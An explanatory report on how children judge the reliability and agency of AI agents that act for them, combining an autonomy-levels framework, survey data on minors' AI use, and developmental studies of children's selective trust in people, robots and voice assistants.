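# How children judge the reliability and agency of AI systems that act for them

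## What changes when an AI system acts for a child?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, sending messages or buying goods. A basic chatbot only replies with text, and the person decides what to do next. The distinction is becoming less clear. UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* describes an industry push towards agents that act semi-autonomously, for example by doing research or making bookings, and suggests that mainstream chatbots may become more proactive as a result.

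Psychologists have long studied how children decide whom to believe, and more recently which robots, voice assistants and chatbots they believe. Most of that research concerns people and machines that tell children things. A child who hands an errand to an agent has to judge what a machine is about to do, or has already done. (A child, strictly, is someone under 13 and a teenager is someone from 13 to 17; "minor" covers both.)

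When an AI system acts for a child, its mistakes may take effect before the child can judge them. Suppose a child asks a chatbot what a friend would like for his birthday and gets a poor suggestion. The child can ignore it, ask a parent or try again. If the child asks an agent to choose and buy the present, a poor choice may be in the post before anyone looks at it, unless someone has built in a pause before the purchase.

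An AI system that acts is not always riskier than one that only answers. A child who believes a wrong answer about medicine can come to harm, while an online basket that nobody has paid for harms no one. The distinction also depends on how an agent is defined. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment, and it counts fetching information from a website as an action. Under that definition, a chatbot that searches the web is already an agent. For a child's safety, whether a system counts as an agent matters less than whether a step changes something outside the conversation before a person has checked it.

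### A birthday present for 20 dollars

A child might tell an AI agent, "Find Sam a birthday present and get it to his house. I have 20 dollars." The agent can use a web browser, a contact list, a way to pay and a messaging app. The errand has six steps, and each can fail in a different way.

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the wish | Turns the sentence into a goal, a price limit and a date | It picks the wrong Sam from the contacts, or leaves delivery costs out of the 20 dollars |
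| Search | Looks through shops for possible presents | It lands on a fake shop, or on toys for a much younger child |
| Compare | Ranks the candidates and selects one | It relies on fake reviews, or selects something Sam already owns |
| Enter an address | Fills in the delivery form | It uses an old address, or gives Sam's name and home address to a dishonest seller |
| Pay | Completes the purchase | It spends more than 20 dollars, accepts a subscription, or charges a parent's card |
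| Message the family | Tells Sam's parents that a parcel is coming | It writes to the wrong person, spoils the surprise, or reveals something private |

Some of these mistakes are easier to undo than others. A mistake in the first three steps does the child little harm, because it only produces a bad shortlist. A shop may refund a payment, but nobody can take back an address once a seller has it, or a message once Sam's mother has read it.

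Early mistakes can also affect later steps. If the agent picks the wrong Sam at the start, the address and the message will both match that Sam, and a child who checks one against the other will find that they agree. Feng and colleagues point out that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. For example, if an agent got each of the six steps right 95 times in 100, and errors at each step were independent, it would complete the whole errand correctly only about 74 times in 100.

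### Trust, delegation and supervision

An *informant* is a person or machine that gives a child information the child cannot immediately check. *Selective trust* means believing some informants more than others because of cues such as past accuracy. For example, a child who has heard one adult call a ball a shoe may turn to a different adult for the name of an unfamiliar object.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the informant's actual reliability. A child who prefers the friendlier of two equally accurate people is selective but not calibrated. *Overtrust* means trusting an informant or agent more than its reliability warrants. If an agent gets delivery addresses right four times in five and the child never checks them, the child overtrusts it, even when the address is right and the parcel arrives.

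*Agency attribution* is a child's belief that something has goals, knowledge, feelings or choices of its own. For example, a child might think the agent knows or likes Sam. Such a belief could plausibly change how closely the child checks the agent's work, regardless of how reliable the agent has been.

Writers also use "agency" for the child's own ability to act on purpose and bring about what he or she wants. *Agency in Child–AI Interaction* (Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 studies from human–computer interaction research, draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, or relying on others to act on one's behalf. Adults usually control children's lives directly, so children already get things done through them often. A parent who buys Sam's present is a proxy who may well know Sam, has bought things before, and will have to deal with Sam's family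 if something goes wrong.

*Delegation* is giving an agent a goal and the authority to pursue it. That authority can be limited. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes how, under Europe's updated digital identity rules, an electronic "wallet" can carry a statement of an agent's spending caps, how long its authority lasts, and which actions it covers. The child's instruction to buy Sam a present includes a cap of 20 dollars but no end date, and it doesn't specify whether the agent may create a shop account in the child's name.

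*Supervision* means setting the agent's task, following what it does, noticing errors, and stopping or correcting it. A child might manage one part and fail at another. For example, a child who sees that the present is wrong for Sam may not know how to cancel the order. One common aid is an *approval step*, where the agent must wait for a person to say yes before it continues.

### Five levels of autonomy

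How much a person can supervise an agent depends on how its developers built it. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is its capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. A developer worried about the birthday errand could therefore reduce the agent's agency by removing the payment tool, or keep the tool and reduce the agent's autonomy by making it wait for approval.

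Feng and colleagues' framework has five levels, each named for the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they work through one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at all five levels with the same model, tools and computer environment. The same exercise works for the birthday errand.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The child plans the errand, opens the shop's website, chooses a craft kit, types the address and pays. The agent may suggest search terms or summarise reviews, but it takes no action unless the child requests or approves it.

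A level 2 user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and the child edits it and then divides up the work. The child might have the agent compare prices, for example, but choose the present themselves. Both can see each other's progress, and the child can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

At level 3, the child is a *consultant* and has less to do. The agent plans and carries out most of the errand, and asks the child for information only the child can supply, such as whether Sam still likes dinosaurs. The child can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control directly.

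At level 4 the child is an *approver*. The agent selects the present, fills in the form and asks the child yes or no before it pays. The child can specify beforehand which actions need approval. Otherwise, the agent contacts the child only when it gets stuck, for example because it needs a password, or when it reaches another consequential action.

At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent buys the present, sends it and writes to Sam's parents. The child can only read a log of what it did and press an emergency off-switch. Pressing the switch after the payment has gone through does not bring back the 20 dollars. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a stronger case for it in closed environments, where the agent cannot affect the outside world. This errand does not meet that condition, because it involves a shop, a courier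 and another family.

Giving the agent less autonomy gives the child more control and more work. An operator has to plan the whole errand. A collaborator has to know what the agent does badly to divide the tasks well. An approver has almost nothing to do, but the approval is meaningful only if the child has read the address and the total. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, and their framework doesn't specify the user's age. Which levels suit which ages depends on which mistakes children of each age can notice and correct.

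Feng and colleagues propose testing an existing agent's level by running it on a task with no user involvement, then gradually increasing that involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. But the test doesn't separate agents that need a person because their developers built in a pause from agents that cannot do the job alone. The difference matters for a child, because the first kind stops before paying, while the second may go ahead and make a mistake.

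### Whose agent is it?

So far the child has been directing the agent. There are two other situations, and both put the child in a weaker position.

When *a minor directs an agent*, the minor sets the goal and gives the instructions, usually through their own account. The five levels describe this case directly.

Sometimes a child gives commands to an adult's agent, such as a browser agent on a parent's laptop that already has access to the parent's card and address book. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so by their definition the child is the user, even though the money, contacts and settings belong to the parent. If the parent has switched off approval for purchases under 50 dollars, that setting, which was meant for an adult, also applies to the child. The agent may have no way to tell which of them is asking.

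In the remaining case, *an adult's agent handles matters that affect a minor*. Sam's father may have an agent that answers messages and keeps the family calendar. It could confirm Sam's address to the sender, or decline the parcel, without Sam knowing. Sam is not the user and has no role at any of the five levels, so his skill at judging machines does not help him.

One birthday present can involve more than one of these situations. The child's agent writes to Sam's family, the father's agent replies, and the two agents decide where a parcel for a minor will go.

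### How many minors use AI, and how many use agents?

The main source for the United States is the 2026 AI Census, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 67% had used an AI chatbot, with use rising from 58% among those aged 9 to 12 to 71% among those aged 13 to 15 and 77% among those aged 16 or 17. Overall, 86% had used AI of any kind, including the AI summaries in search results, and 24% used some form of AI daily.

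A different survey from the same organisation, of 1,211 people in the same age range, is the basis for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). It found that 65% had ever used AI in their free time, including 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The 65% is not directly comparable with the 67% from Common Sense Media's AI Census, which counted use anywhere. In the census, 47% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on a school device, and a question about free time would miss much of that use.

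Parents seem to know about only some of their teenagers' chatbot use. The Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager does.

Figures from elsewhere are also high, but they vary. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) found that 78% of 10- to 17-year-olds in Australia had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, though the 1,950 participants came from an online panel rather than a random sample. In *He Just Does Everything Right. He's Simply Smart*, Lampert and Thiel (2026) cite a survey of 17 European countries in which 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used generative AI in the past month.

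The UK communications regulator Ofcom (2026) reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, while Nominet's *Almost all young Brits use AI* (2026) gives 97% for the same ages. The 41-point gap is probably due largely to differences in how the two surveys defined AI. In the American figures, the definition alone changes the result by 19 points.

There is far less evidence for much of the world. UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) estimates that at least 20 million children in ten countries have used AI. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), which covers ten countries including Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, calls the evidence sparse.

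No known survey measures how many minors use AI agents. Common Sense Media asked about five kinds of tool (search summaries, chatbots, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants) and seven uses, ranging from entertainment and schoolwork to talking over personal problems. Neither list includes buying, booking or sending something on the minor's behalf, so a minor who has used a chatbot only for homework would give the same answer as one who has had it shop for them.

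Adding the word "agent" to a questionnaire might not help much, because Ofcom observed that many children did not appear to distinguish between different AI tools. Researchers would probably learn more by asking whether an AI system has ever bought, booked or sent anything for the person answering, and whether anybody checked first.

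## How do young children decide which people to believe?

Since 2004, psychologists have studied how young children judge informants by running many versions of one experiment. A child watches two people name things, notices that one of them gets the names wrong, and then decides which person to believe about the name of something new. Other researchers later used the same design with robots and voice assistants.

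### The naming experiment

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced 3- and 4-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. The children could then learn names for new objects from either person. Names suit this kind of test because a child cannot work out alone what an object such as a lemon juicer is called just by looking at it.

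In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), children watch a film of two women in different coloured shirts sitting at a table. A man puts down a brush and asks each woman what it is. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child for the right name. After four familiar objects, the man brings out an unfamiliar one, such as the plastic flapper from a toilet, and the women give it different made-up names, "fep" and "riff".

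The experimenter can then ask the child three kinds of question. For an *explicit judgement* question, the child says which woman was not very good at answering. For an *ask* question, the child chooses which woman to consult before either has named the new object. For an *endorse* question, the child chooses between the two names after hearing both. A child who guesses will side with the more accurate woman about half the time, so researchers look for scores above 50%.

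In the 2004 experiment, children who could consistently identify the reliable or the unreliable person later preferred the new names given by the reliable one. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, followed this with three experiments on 119 preschoolers. In the first, 4-year-olds predicted which person would be right in future, chose to ask that person and accepted the names that person gave, but 3-year-olds did not. In the second, one person admitted to not knowing the names, and both age groups preferred the person who knew them. In the third, children showed the same preference when learning what an object was for, so it isn't limited to words.

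Koenig and Harris suspected that 3-year-olds took a speaker's ignorance into account but not her errors because they did not yet understand false belief, the idea that a person can sincerely think something untrue. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by showing children a crayon box with candles inside and asking what a friend who had never opened it would expect to find. Once the researchers controlled for age, children's answers did not predict whom they trusted. Even the 18 children who got every false-belief question wrong preferred the accurate woman when she had made no mistakes. The evidence against a link between false-belief understanding and trust is not strong, because the crayon-box task was hard enough that 4-year-olds scored no better than chance, and another team had found a link using a similar trust task.

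A simpler explanation is that 3-year-olds lose track of who said what. Pasquini and colleagues kept each woman in the same seat, referred to her by the colour of her shirt and used four familiar objects instead of three. With those changes, 3-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's new names 67% of the time. In a separate study, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that 3- and 4-year-olds still preferred the accurate informant up to a week later.

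### People who are right some of the time

Few people are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman made mistakes, in two experiments with 41 and 57 children. The table shows the share of endorse questions on which children chose the more accurate woman's answer.

| Familiar objects named correctly | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 67% | 88% |
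| 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 3 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 51% | 62% |

The 3-year-olds chose well only when one woman had a perfect record. Pasquini and colleagues infer that children this age trust everyone at first but stop trusting a person who makes one mistake. Some children, mostly 3-year-olds, objected when the experimenter asked which of two imperfect women was "not very good", because they thought the description fitted both. The hardest condition, in which one woman was right 3 times out of 4 and the other once, doesn't fit this explanation. There, 3-year-olds did better than chance at judging the women, although they did not use that judgement when they chose a name.

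The 4-year-olds accepted more names from the more accurate woman in every condition, though in the hardest one they showed no preference about whom to ask. They may have been tracking either the number of errors each woman made or the proportion she got wrong. Pasquini and colleagues proposed a test. Suppose Beth is right 4 times out of 8 and Cath 0 times out of 4. A child who tracks proportions should prefer Beth, while one who only counts errors should have no preference, because each woman made four.

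Later work suggests that the skill is unreliable at age 4. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies of 374 children aged 4 to 7, with informants whose errors differed in degree. The 4-year-olds identified the more accurate informant 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while the 7-year-olds did so 88% of the time. Knowing who is more accurate does not guarantee that a child will accept that person's answers. The 7-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate informant 80% of the time but accepted that informant's answers only 59% of the time.

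### How much should a track record count?

Mathematicians have a standard way to turn a track record into an estimate, known as Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a person has some fixed chance, *p*, of being right, and a child begins with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The child then hears *s* correct statements and *f* wrong ones. Each possible value of *p* now gets a weight of *p* to the power *s* times (1 − *p*) to the power *f*, which is how well that value explains the record. The weighted average of *p* is:

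(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is the same as starting with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, then adding the real ones.

Someone who gets four out of four right scores 5/6, or 0.83. Three out of four gives 0.67, one out of four gives 0.33, and none out of four gives 0.17. The estimate for a perfect record stays below 1 because four answers are not much evidence. Forty out of forty would give 0.98.

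The formula matches the order of the 4-year-olds' results fairly well. The gap between the two women's estimates is 0.67 when one is always right and the other always wrong, and 0.33 when one gets three right and the other gets one. Two other conditions, 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 and 3 of 4 against 0 of 4, both have a gap of 0.50. In the first experiment, 4-year-olds scored 80% in both of these. The 3-year-olds scored 68% and 50% respectively, so something other than the size of the gap mattered to them, probably whether either woman had made no mistakes.

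This doesn't show that 4-year-olds do the calculation. The formula also isn't always appropriate, because it assumes that a person's reliability stays the same. It still gives 0.89 for someone who was right forty times last year and has been wrong four times this week. Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that people's reliability is likely to fluctuate, so children have to keep updating their judgments of it.

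It also treats every statement as the same kind of evidence, which children don't always do. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. The children went to the first for a name and the second for a repair.

### When accuracy competes with familiarity

Young children consider how similar and familiar a person is, as well as how accurate. When two informants are equally knowledgeable, young children prefer the one who is more like them, such as someone with a native accent or of the same gender, according to *Development of strategic social information seeking*. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) compared children's trust in their own preschool teacher with their trust in a stranger. The 4-year-olds preferred the teacher at first, and continued to if she named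 familiar objects correctly. They switched to the stranger if the teacher got all the names wrong and the stranger got them right.

The broadest evidence comes from *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2019), which pooled 88 experiments with children aged 3 to 6 in three meta-analyses. The first found that children had a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, and that 4-year-olds were more likely than 3-year-olds to accept that person's answers. The second found a medium-to-large preference for informants with positive social characteristics, such as group membership and attractiveness.

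The third meta-analysis covered cases where the two kinds of cue conflict, such as when an outsider is accurate and a member of the child's own group is not. Tong, Wang and Danovitch report that 3-year-olds did not prefer the more knowledgeable person, but 4- to 6-year-olds consistently did.

That last finding may be less firm than it sounds. Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, reviewed studies of past accuracy and reported median effect sizes as *d*, the difference in standard deviations (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). For accuracy alone, the median was about 0.6 at age 3, and at age 4 it was 0.80 for ask questions and 0.96 for endorse questions. When social cues interfered, the medians fell to −0.03 and −0.17, so the preference for the accurate person disappeared. A single figure for all ages could hide an improvement after age 3. But Sobel and Finiasz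 (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, also read the third meta-analysis more cautiously, noting that it found no overall preference on ask questions and only a weak effect of age.

It's also hard to say when a social cue is irrelevant. Sobel and Finiasz observe that a native speaker may well know more words of the language than a foreigner. A child who prefers the native accent in a naming game could be showing favouritism or making a sensible guess.

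Sobel and Finiasz analyzed 63 papers with 6,525 participants, mostly aged 2 to 6, and separated the three kinds of question. Children got better with age at judging informants and at choosing whom to ask, but their answers about whose claim to accept hardly changed. This suggests that children develop an understanding of who is worth consulting. Choosing someone to consult is closer to delegation than accepting a claim is.

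### Knowledge and helpfulness

A person can be wrong because she doesn't know the answer or because she wants to mislead, and counting her errors doesn't show which. Yet a known liar's answer can be informative, because it rules something out, while an ignorant person's answer is useless.

Children pay some attention to the reasons for a mistake. In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009) had 67 children aged 3 to 5 look for a hidden toy with a puppet's help. The children excused the puppet's earlier errors if it had lacked the information it needed.

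Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of a child who judges knowledge and intent together. When someone names an object, the child in the model has three unknowns: the object's true name (*t*), whether the speaker is knowledgeable (*k*) and whether the speaker is trying to help (*h*). After hearing a label (*l*), the child updates all three using Bayes' rule:

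P(t, k, h | l) ∝ P(l | t, k, h) × P(t) × P(k) × P(h)

The last three terms are what the child believed beforehand. The first is how likely such a speaker would be to use that label, and it depends on what the speaker privately believes (*b*), which the child cannot see. The model therefore averages over the possibilities:

P(l | t, k, h) = Σ P(l | b, h) × P(b | k, t), summed over every possible b

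A knowledgeable speaker always believes the true name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful speaker tends to choose the name that will lead the listener to share the speaker's belief, while an unhelpful one tends to avoid that name.

The same equation describes both halves of the naming experiment. The label is evidence about the speaker when the child already knows that the object is a ball, which fixes *t*, and evidence about the object when the child trusts the speaker.

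Shafto and colleagues fitted the model to 4-year-olds' behaviour in four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Pasquini and colleagues. The fit was best when they assumed that a child starts out 60% confident that a stranger is knowledgeable and 60% confident that she is helpful. Models that included only knowledge or only intent did not capture everything the 4-year-olds could do. The full model also suggests that what changes between ages 3 and 4 may be children's assumptions about other people's helpfulness, rather than their ability to notice errors.

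A game that Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber devised in 2009 shows why children need to judge whether a person is helpful as well as whether she is knowledgeable. Someone looks under two cups, one of which hides a sweet, and then points to a cup. Suppose she always points to the empty one. A child who considers only her knowledge will trust her because she has looked, and will choose the empty cup every time. The same child would find the sweet half the time if the person pointed at random without looking. A child who also realises that the person is unhelpful can pick the other cup and find the sweet every time.

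A child who tracks both knowledge and helpfulness can still be fooled by someone who tells the truth at first and lies later. In a simplified version of the model, each object has four possible names. A knowledgeable helper always gives the right name, a knowledgeable deceiver never does, and an ignorant person picks at random. The child starts out 36% confident (0.6 × 0.6) that the speaker is both knowledgeable and helpful, and is more than 99% confident after four correct names. The child would be just as confident in someone who planned to name four balls and shoes correctly and then lie about something valuable, because the model treats helpfulness as a fixed trait.

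### Believing by default

Many psychologists think that young children start by believing what people tell them and only later learn to doubt it. In 2010 Vikram Jaswal and colleagues attributed this to a "specific, highly robust bias to trust testimony", as Sobel and Finiasz quote them. In one of their experiments, an adult misled 3-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow there while they watched. Both groups looked in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who were told kept believing her.

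The track-record formula can represent a child's initial trust by adding more imaginary right answers to an adult's record. Suppose a child treats every new adult as though she had already been right nine times and wrong once. If the adult is then wrong four times in a row, her estimated chance of being right falls from 0.90 to 9/14, or 0.64, so the child still expects her to be right next time. This initial trust is reasonable if most adults tell the truth, but it lets a liar mislead the child repeatedly before the child stops believing her. It also doesn't explain why speech misled the children for longer than an arrow did.

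The evidence that young children trust people by default is mixed. Sobel and Finiasz describe one experiment in which 2-year-olds learned new words equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant speakers, and several others in which 2-year-olds were already selective. They contrast the idea of a bias with another account, in which even young children check what they hear against what they know, and become more selective mainly because they know more. In *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) regard the preference for reliable speakers as robust from about age 4 but still disputed in younger children. In *Living in a digital ecology*, which compared people with machines, 3- and 4-year-olds kept trusting humans who had already been wrong.

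Children seem to detect deception later than error. At age 3, they can already avoid trusting someone who misnames a brush, provided the other person makes no mistakes. In Mascaro and Sperber's game, a puppet warned the child that the person pointing was a "big liar" who always told lies. By age 4, children used the warning and tended to choose the other cup. Children had to work out for themselves whose advice to take when Kimberly Vanderbilt, David Liu and Gail Heyman (2011) showed 90 of them people who had either helped or tricked others. The 3-year-olds trusted both kinds of person. The 4-year-olds could tell helpers from trickers and were more sceptical, but did not prefer the helpers' advice. Only the 5-year-olds consistently did.

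### From naming games to everyday trust

A naming game leaves out much of what makes trust difficult. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, point out that children rarely have to choose between two informants in everyday life. Usually one person tells them something, and they have to decide whether to believe it. The game also has no consequences for a child who calls a toilet flapper by the wrong invented name.

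In the papers Sobel and Finiasz reviewed, even 2- and 3-year-olds did better than chance on endorse questions after watching only one informant, and by age 4 it made little difference whether children had watched one or two. This suggests that the result doesn't come only from showing children two people side by side. However, one study in the review found that children who met a single inaccurate informant kept relying on her. Sobel and Finiasz also found no clear difference between live people, puppets, photographs and videos, although few studies had used live people for anything but endorse questions.

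The experiments may not measure a single skill. In *Savvy or haphazard?*, 176 children aged 3 to 6 took several tests of selective learning, based on whether informants had been accurate, seemed confident or had been able to see the relevant information. Children's scores on one test mostly did not predict their scores on another. A child who passes the naming test could therefore still be fooled by a confident stranger, and the average for an age group is a poor guide to any particular child.

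Children can also say that one person is right but act on what another person told them. In *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, Boseovski and Thurman (2014) had a zookeeper and a motherly figure tell children about an unfamiliar animal, then invited the children to touch it (it was a stuffed toy in a crate). Younger children said that the zookeeper was right, but they touched the animal more readily when the motherly figure had spoken well of it.

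The best way to address these doubts is to test trust where it has consequences. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) examined whether children aged 3 to 6 would go with a stranger who gave them accurate or inaccurate information, and how long they hesitated. Accuracy made a difference to the 5- and 6-year-olds, so at that age the effect is not limited to made-up words. But accuracy is still not a safe test of a stranger, since someone who wants to lead a child away can make sure to get the facts right.

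## Do young children judge robots and voice assistants by the same test?

Researchers have adapted the naming experiment for machines by replacing one or both of the people with a computer, a robot or a voice assistant. In an early version, Danovitch and Alzahabi found in 2013 that children as young as 3 trusted an accurate computer over an inaccurate one, according to *Just Google It*. When asked why the inaccurate computer had made mistakes, 4- and 5-year-olds said that it lacked knowledge, not that a person had made an error.

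Experiments that compare two robots have had mixed results. In work by Brink and Wellman, cited in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 3- to 5-year-olds learned new words from a robot that had been accurate, but not from one that had been inaccurate. In *What? That's Not a Chair!* (2019), Geiskkovitch and colleagues presented children of the same ages with two real robots, one of which made errors, and found no consistent difference in how much the children trusted them.

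### One informant at a time

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children in Singapore aged 3 to 5. Each child watched a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then decided whether to accept the same informant's names for new ones. The adult copied the robot's movements, according to *Who do children trust more, robots or humans?*, so a livelier manner is less likely to explain any difference in how children responded to the two.

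Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult. The older children also treated the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate adult alike, but the younger ones trusted the inaccurate robot less.

*Living in a digital ecology* reports a similar result for 180 preschoolers in China, whose average age was just over 4. The researchers randomly assigned each child to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person, with an average of 30 children per group. The children believed the accurate machines and doubted the inaccurate ones, but they trusted people even after mistakes.

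Young children are stricter with machines than with people, possibly because they know many more people. Suppose a child treats a new adult as if they had already given nine right answers and one wrong one, but treats a robot as if it had given only one of each. After four correct names, the track-record formula gives the adult 0.93 and the robot 0.83. After four wrong names, the gap is much wider, at 0.64 against 0.17. Li and Yow's younger children showed this pattern, though they could also have felt that it was rude to contradict a grown-up.

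In both experiments the informant was either right or wrong from the start. Flanagan and colleagues tested what happens when a reliable partner begins to make mistakes. They had 168 American children aged 4 to 7 play a word game over a video call with either a woman named Anne or a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot named Nao. In each of eight rounds, the partner, who appeared in recorded clips, suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object. The child then chose a name and immediately saw whether it was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

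In the first round, 61% of children followed Anne and 62% followed Nao, although they knew nothing about either. A child who picked at random would have agreed with the partner a third of the time. Trust rose after two correct answers and mostly held after the first mistake. In the next round, 57% to 68% of children still followed the partner, depending on the group. After a second mistake, the share fell to 43% or less in every group.

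The children reacted to mistakes more strongly than the track-record formula would predict. After four right answers and two wrong ones, the formula still gives a partner an estimated 5/8 chance of being right, so following the partner would be the best choice. But if a robot has broken or a person has started playing tricks, the latest answers matter most.

After each mistake, some partners admitted it, some admitted it and apologised, and some gloated about having given the wrong answer. Trust fell fastest when the partner gloated. Children aged 6 and 7 were generally warier than those aged 4 and 5, but they trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic person. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may take a person's apology as good manners and a robot's as sincere.

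The robot's apology in this game should not have reassured anyone, because every answer after it was also wrong. The finding about apologies needs to be replicated, since each of the six groups had only 28 children and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If it holds up, a developer could keep children trusting a faulty machine by programming it to apologize.

In *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues tested in person how 94 Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 lose and regain trust. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes. The child's partner, either a person or a Nao robot, guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The partner guessed correctly at first, then incorrectly, then correctly again. The researchers counted how many rounds the child took to start following the partner, stop, and start again.

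Children were slower to regain trust than to give it initially, and overall it made no difference whether the partner was a person or a robot. Once the researchers adjusted for children's understanding of false belief, 3-year-olds tended to favour the person and 7-year-olds the robot. The difference among 3-year-olds was 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 8, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. Children who understood false belief also followed both partners less readily, perhaps because they realised that neither partner knew where the doll was.

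### A robot against a person

Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 online videos of a person and a robot naming objects. In one pairing both were reliable, in another only the person was, and in a third only the robot was. When the two disagreed about new names, children preferred those given by whichever informant had been reliable. If both had been reliable, they favoured the robot.

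Children also liked the robot more, and its mistakes did not necessarily put them off. Stower and colleagues conclude that children judge a robot's reliability separately from how much they want to interact with it. Children might therefore keep playing with a robot after they stop believing its answers.

*People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023) had Canadian children choose between a robot that named familiar objects correctly and a person who named them wrongly. The 5-year-olds learned significantly more new names from the robot. The 3-year-olds accepted the robot's names and the person's equally often. In a second study, the researchers replaced the first robot, Nao, with Cozmo, which The New Daily (2023) describes as a small truck-shaped robot, and the results were the same.

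The 3-year-olds' even split is surprising, because children of that age can choose the more accurate of two people when one of them makes no mistakes. The 3-year-olds may have forgiven the person's mistakes, or doubted the robot despite its perfect record. The experiments never paired an accurate person with an inaccurate robot, so they can't show which explanation is right.

The same age difference appears when the informants gesture instead of speaking. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a poster presented at a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, tested 3- and 5-year-olds. The 3-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person. The 5-year-olds sided with the robot, even though it showed few signs of agency.

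Children's choices can also depend on the subject matter. An Oxford master's dissertation tested 107 Chinese children with an average age of about five and a half. Each child met four pairs, each made up of a person and a Nao robot who contradicted each other. One pair discussed object names, one physical science, one life science and one mathematics. The robot was accurate for some children, and the person was accurate for others.

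Overall, the children preferred the accurate informant, most clearly for object names. In physical science, they tended to choose to ask the robot, even when it had been inaccurate, but then accepted what the person told them. If children delegate tasks the way they choose whom to ask, they might give a task to a machine whose answers they would not believe.

### Which questions go to the machine?

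A machine can be a reliable source of facts about kiwi fruit but have no information about a child's best friend. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, ran two studies, each with 40 children aged 4 or 5 and 40 aged 7 or 8. The children could rely on an unfamiliar voice assistant or on a person the experimenter introduced as her friend. The older children were more likely to trust the assistant about facts and the friend about the experimenter. They divided their questions the same way when they could choose whom to ask. Having a voice assistant at home did not affect whom they asked.

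Younger children made this distinction less clearly. Girouard (2021) reported in *Is the Device Always Right?* that they trusted the assistant even for personal information about the researcher. A 5-year-old choosing a present for Sam might therefore ask a voice assistant what Sam likes, while an 8-year-old would be more likely to ask Sam's brother.

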